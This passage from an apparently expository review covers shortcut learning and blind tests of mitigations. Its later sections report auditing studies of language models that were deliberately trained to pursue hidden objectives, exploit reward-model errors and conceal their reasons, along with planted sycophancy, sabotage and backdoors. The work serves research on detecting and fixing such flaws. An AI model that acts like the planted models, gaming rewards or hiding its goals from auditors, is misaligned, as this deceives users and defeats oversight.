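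Group DRO, a standard mitigation, uses the group label of every training image to minimize the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) in whichever group is doing worst. Labelling every image is expensive, so Liu and colleagues proposed JTT ("just train twice"), which does without group labels in training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, but stop early, when it has typically learned the shortcut and not the exceptions.
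2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second classifier on the same data, with each of those images repeated several times.

Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the images collected in the second step, about 16 times their share of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. Across these and two text datasets, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

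But JTT still requires choosing when to stop training the first classifier and how many times to repeat the images it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images that had group labels. For JTT and two similar methods, CVaR DRO and LfF, they also tried choosing by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. CVaR DRO concentrates training on the images with the highest loss, and LfF uses the failures of a deliberately biased network to guide the training of a second one. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images.

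| Dataset | Basis for choosing the settings | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 78.0% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | 62.5% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 81.1% | 77.2% | 64.4% |
| CelebA | Average accuracy | 40.6% | 24.4% | 36.1% |

When tuned by average accuracy, all three methods did worse than ordinary training, although Liu and colleagues had used group labels to tune ordinary training. Much of the apparent benefit of methods that aren't given background labels came from tuning by people who knew about the background.

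JTT needed few labels. On Waterbirds, it still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, a tenth of the usual number, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Labelling images is therefore a minor obstacle compared with knowing that the background needs a label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners have to know about the spurious correlations and define the groups accordingly, which may be difficult in real applications.

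Researchers had already encountered this problem in domain generalization, where a classifier is trained on several collections of images and then tested on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, complained that some papers did not explain how researchers had chosen their settings, so they may have used the test data. They argued that model selection is itself a learning problem and requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data, so a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting models.

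"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares three rules for choosing among trained networks. The first uses accuracy on unused images from the training collections. The second leaves out each training collection in turn and uses accuracy on the one left out. The third, called an oracle, uses images from the test collection, and the paper does not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark. After 45,900 networks were trained, the paper concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialized methods. On the PACS dataset, ordinary training scored 85.7%, while the best earlier result cited was 84.5%. Some of that difference may come from using a larger network than most earlier work on PACS did.

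According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), most of the specialized methods' gains on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, vanish when researchers stop using the test environment for model selection. This suggests that an invalid selection rule can account for much of a method's apparent improvement.

### Two shortcuts in the same picture

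Waterbirds has only one recognized shortcut, so a good score on it doesn't show what happens to other shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a dataset called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background, and another object to the right. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object, which might be a fire hydrant for an urban car or a cow for a country car. The two shortcuts are independent given the type of car, so both mismatch the car in only 0.25% of training pictures.

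Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy changes from its average on the training mix when the background, the object or both do not match the car. They tested four methods that use shortcut labels: group DRO, DI, SUBG and DFR. DFR retrains only a network's final layer, on data with equal numbers from each group. The table shows the results when they labelled the background but not the object.

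| Method | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −14.6 points | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| DI | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| SUBG | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| DFR | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |

All four methods made the classifier less sensitive to the background and more sensitive to the object. Labelling the object instead had the opposite effect, and the loss from a mismatched background rose from 15.4 points with ordinary training to between 19.1 and 60.2 points with the four methods. When Li and colleagues labelled both shortcuts, DI lost no more than 2.2 points in any of the three cases, so at least one method could handle two shortcuts when it had labels for both.

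The paper describes this pattern as mitigating one shortcut and amplifying the other. Its title compares it to the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. But in the last column, where neither cue matched the car, accuracy rose from 29.3% with ordinary training to between 38.5% and 69.5% with the four methods. Labelling only the object also improved accuracy on these pictures for every method. Knowing about one shortcut helped in the hardest cases, even though the classifier became worse in others.

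The increased sensitivity to the object does not necessarily mean that the classifier gives the object more weight. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence, with 1 point from the car, 2 from the background and 2 from the object, each counting for or against the right answer. If only the object is misleading, the total is

$$1 + 2 - 2 = 1,$$

and the classifier is right. If a mitigation removes the influence of the background, the total becomes

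$$1 - 2 = -1,$$

and the classifier is wrong, although the object has the same weight as before. The background had been masking the classifier's reliance on the object. Li and colleagues' figures cannot by themselves separate this from a real increase in the object's weight.

The distinction matters little to anyone using the classifier. The classifier now makes more mistakes on cars next to unusual objects, but a test that varied only the background would show an improvement. The mitigation is like one that stops a mouse from going to the corner, after which the mouse follows the dish instead.

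Li and colleagues also tested methods that infer the groups from a partly trained classifier's behaviour, including JTT and EIIL, the environment-inference method that Lin and colleagues had tested. The results depended on how long that first classifier had trained. With one pass through the data, JTT reduced the loss caused by a mismatched background from 15.3 to 8.1 points but increased the loss caused by a mismatched object from 11.2 to 13.3. With two passes, the background loss was 23.3 points and the object loss was 5.3. EIIL showed the same reversal.

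A classifier learns the two shortcuts at different speeds. After one pass, the first classifier's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After the second, the background match had fallen to about 71% and the object match had risen to over 70%. A researcher who measured only the background would therefore choose one pass, while a researcher who measured only the object would choose two. Either could report that they had successfully mitigated a shortcut without using shortcut labels in training.

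Li and colleagues' own proposal, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, such as pictures with the backgrounds swapped. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It needs no labels for individual images, but its designers have to know which types of shortcut are present. They justify this requirement by pointing out that mitigating shortcuts without any prior assumptions is theoretically impossible.

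### A watermark nobody had planted

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, one of the most widely used image collections. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently because the pictures came from carton manufacturers. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

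This is closer to a test against an unanticipated proxy than anything in UrbanCars, because researchers had developed several of the mitigations before Li and colleagues identified the watermark. Those mitigations did not help much. With only the final layer retrained, the watermark lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 25.40 points. The drop was 26.40 points with JTT, 26.19 with LfF and 25.93 with training on images whose textures had been altered. It was considerably larger with EIIL, at 33.48 points.

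For the texture method, Li and colleagues count the result as amplification, partly because the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. The result is much better evidence that the method's benefit did not extend to the watermark than that the method increased reliance on it.

Changes not aimed at any particular shortcut were more effective. One much larger network, trained on ImageNet alone with a different method, lost only 3.5 points of accuracy when the watermark was added. General improvements can therefore make a classifier less vulnerable to a shortcut that nobody had in mind. But this network still relied on the watermark to some extent, since adding it raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points.

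### Digits, clothes and two colours

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) directly compares mitigations with and without group labels. It proposes EVaLS, a method that uses no group labels even for model selection, and introduces a dataset, Dominoes-CMF, to test it on an unlabelled shortcut.

Each image has two halves, like a domino. The top half shows a vehicle or an animal, and the task is to say which. The bottom half shows either a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, coloured red or green. The bottom half therefore contains two shortcuts:

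- Style, the known shortcut, matches the class 75% of the time. Vehicles usually appear above digits and animals above clothes.
- Colour, the shortcut treated as unknown, matches the class 85%, 90% or 95% of the time, depending on the version of the dataset. Vehicles usually come with red and animals with green.

At the strongest setting, only 250 of the 20,000 vehicles appear above green clothes, where both shortcuts point to the wrong answer. An ordinary classifier correctly identified 36.84% of such vehicles, compared with 99.63% of vehicles above red digits.

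Ghaznavi and colleagues started from ordinary classifiers and applied three methods that retrain only the final layer. DFR used the style labels to balance the data for retraining. EVaLS-GL chose its retraining data without group labels but used the style labels for model selection. EVaLS did not use the style labels. The researchers scored every classifier by its worst accuracy across all eight combinations of class, style and colour, averaged over three runs.

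| Method | Use of style labels | Colour matches 85% | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 68.27% | 50.6% | 36.84% |
| DFR | Retraining and model selection | 70.71% | 60.2% | 42.74% |
| EVaLS-GL | Model selection | 70.13% | 63.6% | 48.53% |
| EVaLS | None | 72.97% | 67.1% | 51.15% |

At 90% and 95%, the methods that used the style labels less did better, probably because balancing by style leaves the colours unbalanced. If equal numbers of vehicles appear above digits and clothes, nearly all the vehicles may still be paired with red, so retraining still rewards the use of colour. EVaLS looks for images on which the classifier does badly, and these include exceptions to either shortcut. At 85%, the differences are too small to rank the methods, because EVaLS's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs.

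This result is encouraging for mitigations that do not target a named shortcut, but EVaLS still leaves most of the problem unsolved. At the strongest colour setting, its accuracy in the worst group is barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues also ran DFR with labels for both style and colour, and report that its accuracy was 34.55% lower at this setting when it used style labels alone. If that means percentage points, DFR with both sets of labels scored about 77%, and EVaLS recovered roughly a quarter of the difference between the two DFR versions. Average accuracy also fell, from 95.37% with ordinary training to 77.5% with EVaLS.

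DFR did better than ordinary training at all three settings. This is compatible with the UrbanCars results because the score is accuracy on the worst-performing group, usually one in which both shortcuts fail, and partly informed methods improved accuracy on such pictures in UrbanCars too. Li and colleagues rejected worst-group accuracy as their main measure for this reason. The Dominoes-CMF score cannot show whether DFR became more sensitive to colour when only colour was misleading.

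Colour was unlabelled, but EVaLS's designers knew the method would face it, because they built the dataset and chose colour as its second shortcut. The experiment shows what EVaLS can do without labels, but it does not test the case where the designers have never thought of colour.

### What takes the place of the labels

EVaLS replaces group labels with information from a classifier that has already learned its shortcuts. It works as follows:

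1. Divide some held-out images into two sets.
2. In the first set, take the k images with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss in each class, and retrain the final layer on them.
3. In the second set, use EIIL to divide each class into two environments on which the original classifier behaves differently.
4. Repeat the retraining with different values of k, and keep the version with the best accuracy in its worst environment.

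This procedure assumes that exceptions to a shortcut tend to have high loss and images that fit it tend to have low loss. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that, if the classifier's scores for each group follow a bell curve, taking images from both ends can produce a balanced set under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that scores vary at least as much among the exceptions as among the other images. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA met that condition, but checking this required group labels.

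The assumption fails if a shortcut has no exceptions in the data, because the shortcut then gives no image a high loss. It can also fail if the original classifier relies mainly on the intended feature, as happened with EIIL on Lin and colleagues' images of digits when colour was the feature to learn. Ghaznavi and colleagues say their method is consistent with the impossibility result behind that experiment, because they do not claim to identify which features are spurious. They aim to make a trained model rely less on the shortcuts it has learned. That aim is sensible if those shortcuts, and not the intended feature, account for the pattern of losses.

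It is also hard to tell whether EVaLS suits a new dataset. In datasets with a strong spurious correlation, the share of exceptions differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two environments that EIIL produced. The difference was 0.8 points in one class of CivilComments, a collection of online comments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two classes of MultiNLI, a sentence-comparison dataset. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore treat both datasets as outside EVaLS's scope. But they calculated these differences from group labels, which someone facing an unknown shortcut would not have.

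On the standard image benchmarks, EVaLS comes close to methods that use the labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% for DFR and 66.4% for ordinary training. On CelebA the figures were 85.3%, 88.3% and 47.4%. Both benchmarks, however, test against shortcuts that the researchers already knew about.

On Waterbirds, EVaLS, like DivDis, also relied on held-out images chosen with knowledge of the shortcut. It uses the benchmark's validation set, which shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water, both to retrain the final layer and to choose k. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars validation set without either spurious correlation, so EVaLS's 82.1% there may have benefited in the same way. A company that hasn't recognized a shortcut in its data would probably have the same shortcut in its validation images.

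### Several shortcuts in more recent work

Another approach is to find the shortcuts first. According to *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal*, earlier work assumes that researchers either know the possible shortcuts in advance or can discover them with tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction. The paper proposes identifying the relevant shortcuts efficiently and then using them to build a more robust model.

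Unlabelled shortcuts may be harder to find when some are much stronger than others. *MiMu* (2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on a small version of ImageNet with several shortcuts. The networks relied heavily on the background and only weakly on a watermark. If that pattern is common, researchers may fix the strong shortcut and miss a weak one. The weak one could then become more important, since UrbanCars shows that removing one cue can expose a classifier's reliance on another.

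It is unclear whether mitigations handle unlabelled shortcuts any better than they did when Li and colleagues asked the field to stop assuming that there is only one shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for detecting and correcting shortcuts. All of its correction methods except CFKD require group labels. It considers one shortcut at a time, though it acknowledges that several can be active at once. Such a comparison can identify the best method for a named shortcut, but it cannot detect the side effects that Li and colleagues found in UrbanCars.

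## Blind tests with a planted flaw

In a blind test, one group plants a flaw in a system and does not tell a second group what it is. The second group examines the system and gives an answer, which the first group marks. EVaLS was not tested this way, because its designers had chosen the unlabelled shortcut themselves.

Planting the flaw also provides a correct answer to score against. If a team examines a network with no planted flaw and reports nothing wrong, nobody can tell whether the team missed something. But a planted flaw is useful only if it is a fair substitute for a real one. The same condition applied to the pulses that physicists used to calibrate gravitational-wave detectors.

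Nearly all the blind tests so far have asked the second group to find the flaw, not to fix it.

### Image classifiers with a hidden signal

In an early example, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imagined an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They asked whether the engineer could discover this with explanation methods, which are tools for showing what a network's answers depend on.

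The tests used three planted signals: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class. For example, the tag appeared only on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so a network for estimating bone age could use the tag instead of the bones. Signals were planted in the same way in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the signal's class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

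The blind tests covered three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution maps the pixels that matter most to a model's answer. Concept activation measures how much the model's prediction of a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

For feature attribution, the paper uses separate measures for known and unknown signals, based on a score of how similar two maps look. It treats scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four attribution methods on the hand X-rays.

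| What the measure compares | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal: the spurious network's map of an image with the signal, and a map that marks only the signal (higher is better) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown signal: the spurious and normal networks' maps of images without the signal (lower is better) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm: the spurious and normal networks' maps of images with the signal (lower is better) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

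An engineer who suspected the tag could therefore confirm it by looking at the map of a tagged image, but the maps did not reveal the blur even to someone looking for it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The scores alone support this conclusion less clearly, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4 on the second measure, meaning the two networks' maps looked different. But an engineer who has only the spurious network has no normal one to compare it with. Guided backpropagation, which best identified a known tag, scored 0.75, so its maps for the two networks were the most similar and would have given the engineer the least warning.

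The other two kinds of explanation also depended on knowing what to look for. When the researchers tested for the flaws by name, concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal networks. They also tried cutting images into segments automatically so that nobody would have to name a concept, but this picked out the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. Training-point ranking returned training images with the tag if the user started from an image that had it.

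The researchers then gave the tools to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, uninformed | Spurious network, informed |
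|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed people with the concept tool rejected the spurious network. The explanations had some effect on uninformed people, whose median rating of that network was 3 with any of the tools and 4 without one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who used training-point ranking also gave the normal network a 3. Informed people who saw no explanation rated the spurious network higher than the normal one, so a warning alone did not help.

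The explanation methods all date from 2018 or earlier, so as an evaluation of tools these results are now mainly of historical interest. Comparisons between informed and uninformed users are still rare, and this one shows how much a demonstration by someone who already knows the shortcut can exaggerate a tool's value.

### A language model with a hidden objective

With language models, researchers can plant something closer to a goal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented the errors as real, then trained the model to exploit 47 of them.

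The model later exploited errors that it had not practised exploiting. The only thing the errors had in common was that the model had learned that reward models favour them, so Anthropic concluded that the model's objective was to get a high score from reward models, which is a proxy for being helpful to users. Anthropic also trained the model not to reveal its reasons.

Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not how Anthropic had trained it. After an open-ended phase, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

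Three teams succeeded by finding the very small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

One researcher on the best-performing team found the relevant data in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Anthropic later found that searching the training data by meaning, with the same query, found the documents equally well. The autoencoder did better when the search started from one of the model's odd recipes, because a search for similar text found only more recipes.

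Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a small part of the data may not explain what is wrong with a real model. The test differs seriously from goal misgeneralization in this second respect, because no document in CoinRun's training data describes the proxy "move right". The only clue is that the coin never moves, and a person could look at thousands of levels without noticing this.

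A team also can't replay the same game blind once it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, cautions that success after learning the answer is not strong evidence that a team would have succeeded blind.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to make the game repeatable. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, by training on examples of it or on documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, and the combinations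 produced 56 models.

The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on each model. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
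| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues text outside the usual chat format. Prefilling means choosing the first words of the model's answer. Honesty steering shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers.

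One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator with no extra tool rarely discovered this. When given a tool that made the model write users' messages, the investigator saw users who claimed to work at Anthropic and followed up on the clue. With that tool and many generated prompts, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

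Sheshadri and colleagues also examined whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, without an investigator. Good evidence often failed to improve the investigator's success rate, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons:

- The investigator neglected useful tools. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.
- Misleading output distracted it. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued them.
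- It failed to draw the right conclusion. Reports on one model described enthusiasm that grew over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator took it for flattery.

In the blog post that introduced the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing a tool in isolation may give a misleading idea of its practical value. The same could be true of a mitigation with adjustable settings. Its inventors may get good results on a known proxy because they know which settings suit it, while an engineer who doesn't know the proxy may choose badly.

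Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. The success rate across all tools averaged 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest type, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points to what the investigator achieved by chatting. Ordinary training contains no description of the proxy a system will learn, so the models that learned from examples are probably the better guide to goal misgeneralization.

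The investigator was blind, but the people who built its tools were only partly blind. Sheshadri and colleagues developed and tuned the tools on 12 of the models, which covered six of the behaviours. Now that all 14 behaviours are public, later researchers can't be blind to them either. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% with a new version of honesty steering on the models that had learned from documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. It credits a better steering method and new data for computing the steering direction. That explanation may well be right, but results on published behaviours are weaker evidence of how well the method would work on behaviours nobody has described.

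Planting a flaw also doesn't guarantee that the model has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and exceed the unaltered Qwen3-14B's rate by more than 20 percentage points after allowing for sampling error. Only seven passed, so an investigator that finds nothing in one of the other six may not have made a mistake.

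### Models with nothing planted in them

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and an investigator who guesses wrong nine times still counts as successful if the tenth guess is right. The success rate therefore doesn't show how often the investigator would report a flaw in a model that has none.

An audit at Anthropic included benign models to check for this. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The auditor identified all five correctly. The auditor's confidence that a model was a saboteur was above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both benign models. The auditor still had some suspicions about the benign models, one of which had filed a clearly false report.

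The choice of benign model made a large difference. The audit's two benign models had received extra training and misbehaved more than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. Two of the three saboteurs had average misbehaviour scores no higher than those of the benign models, but all three would have stood out at once against the released version. A fair control should therefore go through similar training, without the planted flaw.

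### Flaws that people can think of and plant

In a blind test, the people looking for the flaw don't know what it is, but whoever planted it does. The test therefore measures how well a method works on flaws that someone has already thought of. A proxy that nobody anticipated could differ systematically from anything researchers would choose to plant.

Researchers must also know how to plant the flaw. Adebayo and colleagues needed signals that a simple program could add to an image. Sheshadri and colleagues used a brief round of extra training. They acknowledge that this changes a small, interpretable part of a network, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. A proxy that an agent acquires over its whole training might not produce such a small, interpretable change.

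Blind tests still provide some evidence about unanticipated proxies. A tool that finds many different planted flaws, without help from anyone who knows what they are, is more likely to find others than a tool that has worked only for its inventors. How much more likely depends on how varied the planted flaws are.

Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it. Detection helps because once designers know about a proxy they hadn't anticipated, they can build environments that distinguish it from the intended goal and train on them, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. But the methods that most need a blind test, such as minimax regret and EVaLS, are meant to work without anyone identifying the proxy, so a detection score doesn't measure how well they work.

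### The nearest thing to a blind test of a repair

Security researchers have come closest to testing repairs blind. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a multi-year programme by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which outside teams competed to detect trojans. In its final year, the programme added rounds for removing them.

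The arrangement had several features of a blind trial. NIST, the US standards agency, produced both clean and poisoned networks, and evaluators separate from the competing teams scored the results on data they had withheld. The teams aimed to remove the trigger's effect while changing the network's accuracy as little as possible. For a round in June 2024, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* provided 288 image classifiers, a known share of which had a trigger, and NIST compiled a separate test set.

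The competitors knew, however, that the flaw would be a trigger, and they could develop their repairs on networks that NIST had poisoned. Even so, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The repairs reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain that a repaired network was clean. They also found that detection methods that worked in one field, such as image recognition, often failed in another.

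A trojan also differs from a misgeneralized goal in where it comes from. An attacker typically adds examples with the wrong answer to the training data, whereas CoinRun's training rewards were all correct. The two overlap, though. Reese and colleagues report that networks often develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass.

Researchers test repairs on misbehaviour planted in language models, but they already know what the misbehaviour is. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) trains models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a cue that points to a wrong option. One of the repairs rewards the model for the true answer and penalizes it for the planted one. This is a reasonable way to test whether further training can remove a known behaviour, but nobody could apply that penalty without knowing the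 planted answer.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a blind trial of a mitigation for planted goals or proxies.

### What a blind trial of a mitigation would require

Such a trial would need three groups of people with different knowledge:

| Group | What it knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planters | The intended goal and every planted proxy | Build the training environments and check that ordinary training produces the proxies |
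| Fixers | The intended goal, but none of the proxies | Apply the mitigation and choose the final models |
| Scorers | The intended goal and the proxies, but not which models received the mitigation | Test every model in distinguishing environments |

The planters would prepare several sets of training environments with the same intended goal. In a maze, the cheese might always lie on a dish in one set, beside a certain pattern of walls in another, and in the best-lit area in a third. A fourth set would have no planted proxy. Before handing over the sets, the planters would train ordinary agents and confirm that most of them followed the proxy, because a mitigation can be credited with removing a flaw only if agents trained without it have that flaw.

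Several proxies are necessary because a narrow method may be lucky once. In the earlier example, where a general method passed a hidden test with probability 0.9 and a narrow one with probability 0.3, a single pass turned even odds into 3 to 1. If a method passes three such tests and the results are independent, the odds become

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^3 = 27 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of about 0.96. With two passes and one failure, the probability is only about 0.56. The tests would not be independent if all three proxies were colours, since a method that happened to suit one colour would probably suit the others.

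The fixers may know the intended goal, because many methods require it and it does not tell them where to look for failure. Their validation levels, however, must contain the same proxy as the training levels. Otherwise the fixers could use validation scores to select a model that pursues the intended goal, even if the mitigation itself had no effect.

The fixers might guess some of the proxies. For example, anyone who has read about CoinRun would think of position. Guessing is acceptable if the fixers would follow the same procedure on a real system, but the planters should include proxies that are not standard examples. The planters would also need new proxies for each round, because a proxy can't be hidden again once it has been revealed.

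The untreated control agents get the same training environments, amount of training and rule for choosing the final model, but no mitigation. Both groups need many random seeds, since the seed alone can change what an agent pursues. If six out of ten untreated agents go to the cheese, seven out of ten treated agents doing so is hardly an improvement. Applying the mitigation to the set without a planted proxy would show how much it harms performance when there is nothing to fix.

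Some training sets should contain two proxies at once, and the scorers should report the result for each separately. Otherwise they could miss side effects like those in UrbanCars. The scorers could also use a check from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, which trains the repaired models further, sometimes on harmless data, to see whether the old behaviour returns.

Even this trial would test only proxies that the planters had thought of. The organizers could reduce that limitation by keeping all the treated and untreated models. If someone later discovered another proxy in the same environments, as Li and colleagues discovered the watermark in ImageNet, the scorers could test the saved models for it. Neither the planters nor the fixers would have known about that proxy during the trial.

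## Fixes for language models, scored on failures named in advance

Researchers who repair language models usually know which proxy they are trying to correct, whereas people applying a mitigation in a blind trial would not. The researchers name a failure, choose benchmarks that measure it, and look for a training method that improves the scores.

The named failure plays the same part here as a known proxy does in a maze. Take sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users instead of holding to the truth, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. A model that aims to please and a model that aims to be accurate behave alike whenever the user is right, so a benchmark separates them by supplying users who are wrong. (The match is loose. If the people who rated a model's answers rewarded flattery, the fault lies in the reward, and the failure is not goal misgeneralization.)

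### Automated researchers and ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for fixes. These "automated alignment researchers", built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, one at a time: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

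For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model that had plenty of room to improve. The search then ran as follows:

1. Four agents survey the published literature.
2. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model.
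4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scores it and posts the result to a shared leaderboard.

The agents are told what to optimize. Their briefing defines the failure, names three to five benchmarks, and gives the model's current score on each, with a hint about what would raise it. It includes no test questions, and one further benchmark is hidden from the agents.

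For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues calculate the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The baseline is the model's score before the repair, and the optimum is 1. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across the n benchmarks:

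$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \text{closed}(b)\right)^{1/n}.$$

Suppose a method closes 0.75 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.60 on another, but leaves a third where it was. The ordinary average would be 0.45, but the geometric mean is

$$(0.75 \times 0.60 \times 0)^{1/3} = 0.$$

If the method closed a tenth of the gap on the third benchmark, its score would rise to about 0.36. An agent therefore can't make up for a neglected benchmark by excelling on the others. The rule doesn't protect against a failure that has no benchmark, because the product includes no score for it.

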